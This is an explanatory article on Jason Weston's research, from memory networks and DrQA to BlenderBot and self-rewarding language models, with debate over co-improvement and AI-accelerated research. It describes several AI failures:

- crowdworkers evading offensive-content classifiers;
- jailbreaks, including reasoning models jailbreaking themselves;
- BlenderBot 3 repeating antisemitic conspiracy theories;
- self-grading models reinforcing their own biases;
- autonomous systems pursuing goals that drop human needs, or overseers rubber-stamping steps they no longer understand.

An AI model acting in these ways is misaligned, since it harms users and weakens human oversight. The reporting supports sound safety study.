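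| Mary returned to the bedroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The sentence about the hallway doesn't mention milk, so the question alone gives no reason to choose it. The first two hops find that John has the milk, and the third finds where John went. Nobody had labeled these two sentences as the ones the network needed.

The mean error rates over the 20 tasks were as follows.

| Model | Supporting sentences marked in training | 1,000 questions per task | 10,000 questions per task |
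|---|---|---|---|
| Extended memory network | Yes | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| End-to-end memory network | No | 12.4% | 4.2% |
| LSTM | No | 51.3% | 36.4% |

The 4.2% comes from a larger network with extra nonlinear steps. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained each end-to-end network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error, because some runs failed badly. Repeated lookups clearly helped. In one comparison, the mean error fell from 25.8% with one lookup to 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three. Some tasks were still too hard with 1,000 questions. For example, the 12.4% network wrongly answered 88% of the questions about finding a route between rooms.

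The team also used the design as a language model, with the preceding words as the memory. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 111 on a standard set of news text, compared with 115 for a tuned LSTM.

### Were memory networks "pre-Transformer"?

Weston describes memory networks as "pre-Transformer". The Transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central calculation closely resembles the two equations above. It compares a query (u) with a set of keys (mᵢ) by dot product, applies softmax, and takes a weighted sum of values (cᵢ). Like the 2015 network, the Transformer also stacks many such layers, adds each layer's output to its input, and gives the network information about position. Vaswani and colleagues cite end-to-end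 memory networks in their background section.

The biggest difference is that a memory network updates only the question at each hop and leaves the stored sentences unchanged, while a Transformer treats every word as a query and updates each word's representation at every layer based on the other words. Each Transformer layer also runs several attention calculations in parallel, followed by a small neural network.

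Weston's group did not introduce attention either. On 1 September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had posted a translation system that computed a weighted blend of the source sentence for each word it produced. *Memory Networks* followed on 15 October, according to the paper's submission record, and still used the hard pick. Weston, Chopra and Bordes cited the translation system but suggested it could be seen as a variant of memory networks with a memory one sentence long, a reading that was generous to their own idea. Sukhbaatar and colleagues instead called their network an extension of Bahdanau's, with several hops per output rather than one.

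The label "pre-Transformer" is therefore fair if it refers to stacking layers of attention without reading the text in sequence, but not if it refers to inventing attention. Parts of the 2014 design, including the marked supporting sentences and the component for revising old memories, didn't carry over. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) criticizes memory networks for having no way to forget, so the number of slots grows with the data.

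### DrQA and retrieval

One lasting advantage of a large memory is that people can change its contents without retraining the network. Bordes, Usunier, Chopra and Weston tested this in *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015). They trained a network to answer questions from Freebase, a large knowledge base, then added facts from another source to see whether the network could use them.

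DrQA applied the same principle to ordinary text. Danqi Chen, Adam Fisch, Weston and Bordes described it in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017). It works in two stages:

1. **Retrieve.** A search program picks five of Wikipedia's roughly five million articles by counting the words and word pairs they share with the question. Rare words count for more. Nothing in this stage involves a neural network.
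2. **Read.** An LSTM reads the paragraphs of those articles and predicts where the answer starts and ends.

The team tested DrQA on SQuAD, a set of questions people wrote about specific Wikipedia paragraphs. Given the right paragraph, DrQA's reader matched the expected answer exactly about 70% of the time. When the system had to search all of Wikipedia, the best version did so 29.8% of the time. Retrieval explains only part of the drop, because the five articles it retrieved contained the answer for 77.8% of the questions. The reader also had far more text in which to pick a wrong answer, and some questions made little sense without their original paragraph.

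Weston calls DrQA "pre-RAG". Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them also at Facebook, introduced the name RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020 for a system that retrieves passages and then writes an answer based on them. Weston's description is accurate in that DrQA has the same two stages. But DrQA could only copy a stretch of text, while RAG generates new sentences. Lewis and colleagues also trained part of the retriever together with the generator.

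Searching documents for answers was also much older than DrQA. Weston and colleagues had described it in 2014 as the classical approach to question answering. DrQA contributed a neural reader that worked over all of Wikipedia, and a simple test of the full task on which others could try to do better.

### From ParlAI to BlenderBot

Researchers soon used memory networks in chatbots. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) cites a 2017 dialogue paper by Bordes and Weston as one application. Also in 2017, Weston and his colleagues released ParlAI, which his GitHub page describes as a framework for training and evaluating models on openly available dialogue datasets. It let researchers run one chatbot on many datasets without rewriting the software for each.

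The group then collected sets of conversations, each meant to teach a particular skill. For Persona-Chat (2018), pairs of crowdworkers got to know each other while playing characters with short written profiles. For *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), Emily Dinan, Stephen Roller, Kurt Shuster, Weston and others had one speaker base replies on retrieved Wikipedia passages. One model they trained on these conversations was a closer forerunner of RAG than DrQA was, because it retrieved passages, selected among them with a memory network built from Transformers, and wrote a reply.

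BlenderBot combined personality, knowledge and empathy in one chatbot. Roller, Dinan, Weston and colleagues described it in *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). They pretrained Transformers of up to 9.4 billion weights on Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of conversations that showed these qualities.

To evaluate BlenderBot, they used a method that Margaret Li, Weston and Roller had published the year before. Crowdworkers compared two complete conversations side by side, one with BlenderBot and one with Meena, a Google chatbot from earlier in 2020. 75% of the judges said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot, and 67% thought it sounded more human. In another comparison, they preferred BlenderBot's conversations to those between two people 49% of the time.

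That last figure overstates how close BlenderBot came to parity with humans, because the conversations were short exchanges between strangers, which hide a chatbot's main faults. Roller and colleagues reported that BlenderBot contradicted itself, repeated itself and made up facts. It processed only the last 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a conversation, so anything earlier had no effect on its replies. The comparison with Meena relied on conversations Google had published, because Google hadn't released the model.

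### Offensive replies and BlenderBot 3

A model trained on Reddit can also learn abusive language. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Samuel Humeau, Bharath Chintagunta and Weston trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would miss. They added these to the training data and repeated the process. The workers tended to avoid swearing and use figurative language or negation instead, so the classifier had to learn more than a list of bad words.

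Jing Xu, Weston, Dinan and colleagues extended this in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). Crowdworkers now talked to the bots and tried to provoke bad replies. A reply could be bad even if its words were harmless on their own, such as "yes" in answer to a racist remark. One defence was to run a classifier on both the user's message and the bot's reply, and change the subject if either looked unsafe. Another was to train the chatbot itself to reply safely to such messages, so that it depended less on a separate filter.

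Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for American adults on 5 August 2022. It had 175 billion weights, searched the internet, stored notes about earlier conversations and invited users to rate its replies. Shuster, Xu, Weston and colleagues wanted this feedback because crowdworkers don't talk to a chatbot the way the public does.

Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, journalists and other users were posting conversations in which it repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and claimed that Donald Trump was still president, even though it had access to a search engine. It also criticized Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which drew more amusement than concern. The safety classifiers hadn't blocked any of these responses.

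Meta kept the demonstration running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public testing as necessary. She reported that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsensical. Those rates are low, but they exclude bad replies that nobody flagged, and a handful of bad conversations dominated the coverage.

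## What is his role at Meta now, and what does he argue about self-improving AI?

In September 2026 Weston's online profile listed him as senior director and research scientist at Meta and visiting professor at New York University (NYU). He already had the senior title in November 2025, when his Bluesky profile placed him at FAIR. His Meta AI staff profile still lists him only as a research scientist, as does Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025), a listing for a talk he gave in December 2025.

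Meta has reorganized its AI division during Weston's time there. The Decoder, an AI news site, attributes the changes to the poor reception of Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the startup Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, some of them at FAIR. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director and Meta's chief AI scientist since 2018, left that year and now chairs AMI Labs, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* biography. In 2026, Meta appointed Dawn Song, a computer scientist known for her work on security, to lead its AI research.

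Weston's own research since BlenderBot has mostly been about language models that help to train themselves.

### A model that scores its own answers

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while the reward model stays frozen. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that this limits the chatbot to what its human judges can recognize as good, and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the chatbot. They proposed using one model to both generate answers and score them.

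Weizhe Yuan worked at both Meta and NYU. The team also included Kyunghyun Cho of NYU, one of the three inventors of the 2014 attention mechanism for translation. Two other members were long-standing collaborators of Weston's: Jing Xu, who had worked with him on chatbot safety, and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, who had worked with him on end-to-end memory networks.

They started from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round of self-training then went as follows:

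1. **Collect new prompts.** A language model writes new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
2. **Write answers.** The model being trained writes four different answers to each prompt.
3. **Score them.** The same model grades each answer out of 5. The rubric gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model grades every answer three times, and the average counts.
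4. **Form a pair.** The best and worst answers become the "chosen" and "rejected" answers. If the four scores are 4.0, 3.3, 4.7 and 2.7, the third answer is chosen and the fourth rejected. If all four tie, the prompt is dropped.
5. **Train on the pairs.** The resulting model starts the next round.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Let d be the log of the probability that the model writes the chosen answer, minus the same quantity for the rejected one, and let d₀ be the value of d before the round began. The loss is

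−log σ(β(d − d₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start d equals d₀, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises d by 10, σ becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The model therefore learns to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The team tested each version on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

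| Version | New training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Human-written answers and grading examples | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs scored by M1 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs scored by M2 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the model trained on its own scores in only two of them, because M1 learned only from the starting data. M3 scored higher on the leaderboard than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4, all strong systems at the time but now long outdated.

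The last column is the share of answer pairs that the model put in the same order as people did. It matters most for the claim that the model also improves as a judge. Agreement was 65.1% before the model was trained on the grading examples, which the team had filtered against human rankings. Training on those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added only 3 more.

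The training also relied on other models. Another Meta chatbot, already trained on human preferences, wrote the new prompts in the main experiments, and the team used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round of training.

The answers also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain part of the gain, since automatic judges tend to favour long answers. To check GPT-4's verdicts, they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.27 to 57.70 between M1 and M3. The team concluded that self-training mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge. They expected the gains to level off eventually, and they ran no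 safety tests.

### Errors in the judge

A model that grades itself can reinforce its own mistakes. If it overrates confident answers, it will choose them over careful ones, train on those choices, and write more confidently in the next round. It will then rate those answers highly too, because nothing inside the loop corrects the bias.

Six months after the first paper, Tianhao Wu, Yuan, Xu, Sukhbaatar, Weston and others tried to train the judge directly, in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model now had a third job. After grading an answer several times, it compared the gradings and decided which was better. It then trained on pairs of gradings as well as pairs of answers. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 22.9% to 39.4%. These win rates are corrected for answer length, so longer answers alone don't explain the improvement,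 and the figures aren't comparable with those in the table above. But one model still does all three jobs, so if it can't detect that a confident answer is wrong, it may also miss the fault in a grading that praises the answer.

Another problem appears even if the judge is right. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, so each pair of chosen and rejected answers gives it less to learn from. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). Over four rounds of self-rewarding, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by a separate model, shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

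They also explained why this stalls DPO. Each weight update is proportional to the difference between the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the direction that makes the rejected answer more likely. Wang and colleagues proved that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. When the answers are nearly the same, the two directions cancel and training stops making progress.

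Their remedy restores the training signal by keeping the chosen and rejected answers from becoming too similar. The rejected answer can come from the original model, whose answers don't improve from round to round. For the chosen answer, they first train a temporary "future" model and use its best answer if it scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this took about as much computing as four ordinary rounds and reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. The current model still does all the scoring, so the remedy doesn't address errors in its judgment.

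A more recent paper from Weston's group, *Self-Improving Pretraining* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate judge and applies it much earlier, during pretraining, partly to improve safety. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever text it reads, including false and abusive passages, and later fine-tuning may not fully undo this. The judge, a finished model, compared the original continuation of each passage, a rewritten version and the new model's own attempts, rating them for quality, safety and factual accuracy. The new model learned mostly from the original and rewritten text at first, then increasingly from its own best attempts. The team reported relative improvements of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety over standard pretraining. Because the judge is a separate model, its standards don't drift as the new model learns, but the new model can still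 pick up the judge's blind spots.

### Co-improvement

In December 2025 Weston and Jakob Foerster, a colleague at FAIR, argued in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that autonomous self-improvement is a misguided goal for the field because it is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They proposed "co-improvement" instead, which means building AI to do AI research together with people.

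Weston and Foerster think a team of people and AI should find the next breakthroughs in AI sooner than either would alone. Most past breakthroughs combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the AlexNet network on the ImageNet photographs, and people found them only after many dead ends. Weston and Foerster expect that more breakthroughs of this kind are needed. They consider AI "not mature enough yet to fully self-improve", and think that people and AI are currently good at different things. Their claim about speed is a forecast, and they cite no experiment that compares a mixed team with an autonomous system.

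They worry that an autonomous system told to "solve AI" could pursue a version of the goal that leaves out human needs. People who take part in every step have more chances to notice this and change course. People could also use AI to find flaws in its own design, or perhaps to develop systems with mathematical proofs of safety.

Weston and Foerster want researchers to treat collaboration as a skill and train for it. AI became good at coding partly because developers built tests and training data for coding, and they propose doing the same for the rest of research:

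- choosing problems and designing benchmarks
- coming up with methods and planning experiments
- running the experiments and working out what went wrong
- developing safety methods and the values a model should follow
- writing up results and helping groups of people reach agreement

The aim is to improve research rather than produce more papers. They contrast this with "AI scientist" systems that automate the whole process. Foerster helped create one of these systems in 2024.

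The safety argument is weakest where it relies on models becoming more capable. Weston and Foerster suggest that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules, work because models fail to recognize that someone is tricking them, so more capable models could be safer. But in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer notes that recent reasoning models sometimes jailbreak themselves, an example of a safety failure that he says researchers may not have clearly foreseen.

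The proposal's goals are also in some tension. Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to end, like autonomous self-improvement, in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, but they also want people to remain a "necessary" part of every kind of decision. They don't explain what would make people necessary once such a system exists. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took a similar view in his newsletter, calling co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve (*Import AI 437*, 2025).

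Weston and Foerster also defend open research. They want scientists to publish reproducible results, and they criticize companies that cite the risk of misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive is competition. But they accept "managed openness" where publication could cause harm. According to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2025 policy paper that Meta, their employer, had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He also signalled that the company would be more careful about what it released openly.

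### Does this contradict his own research?

On 12 December 2025, Weston gave a talk at Columbia on how language models can improve themselves. According to the abstract in Columbia University's *Self-Improvement of LLMs* (2025), he argued that a fully intelligent system could improve every part of itself, not just its weights. His examples were models that create their own training data, reward themselves and learn to get better at rewarding themselves.

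The two positions are compatible up to a point, because the talk describes what AI will be able to do and the position paper is about who should direct the work. People chose the rubric, data and number of rounds for the self-rewarding model, and a research team could use the technique without giving up control of its project. Weston and Foerster don't call for a halt to any particular line of self-improvement research.

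Still, self-rewarding removes people from the step where human judgment arguably matters most, deciding which answer is better. In their table of self-improvement methods, Weston and Foerster list two unsolved problems with it: making sure the model's values match ours, and checking that its judgments are reliable. They don't offer a rule for when people must check those judgments, which would have connected the position paper to Weston's experiments.

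### The evidence from Anthropic

The premise that AI can't yet fully improve itself dates from December 2025. Eleven months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps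 80%.

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported rapid progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, based on tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

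Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra (2026) added in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

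These findings favour neither co-improvement nor autonomy. Anthropic's researchers were still involved, so people and AI achieved the doubled pace together. That fits Weston and Foerster's claim that collaboration speeds up research, but supporters of autonomy would expect the same result on the way to full automation. METR had no autonomous laboratory to compare with Anthropic, and its estimate covers speed, not whether human involvement made the models safer. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, while much of the work Weston and Foerster want people and AI to share, such as choosing which problems to study, is hard to specify.

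They wrote that there was "still time left" before AI overtakes people at AI research, but a doubled pace shortens that time. Their argument about speed also depends on AI not yet being able to do the research alone. Once it can, people may slow it down, and the case for keeping them involved will rest on safety.

Conitzer doubts that human involvement would provide much safety at that point. People might keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. He compares these people to a judge deciding bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. He argues that if experienced judges already tend to defer to such simple systems, researchers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman one.
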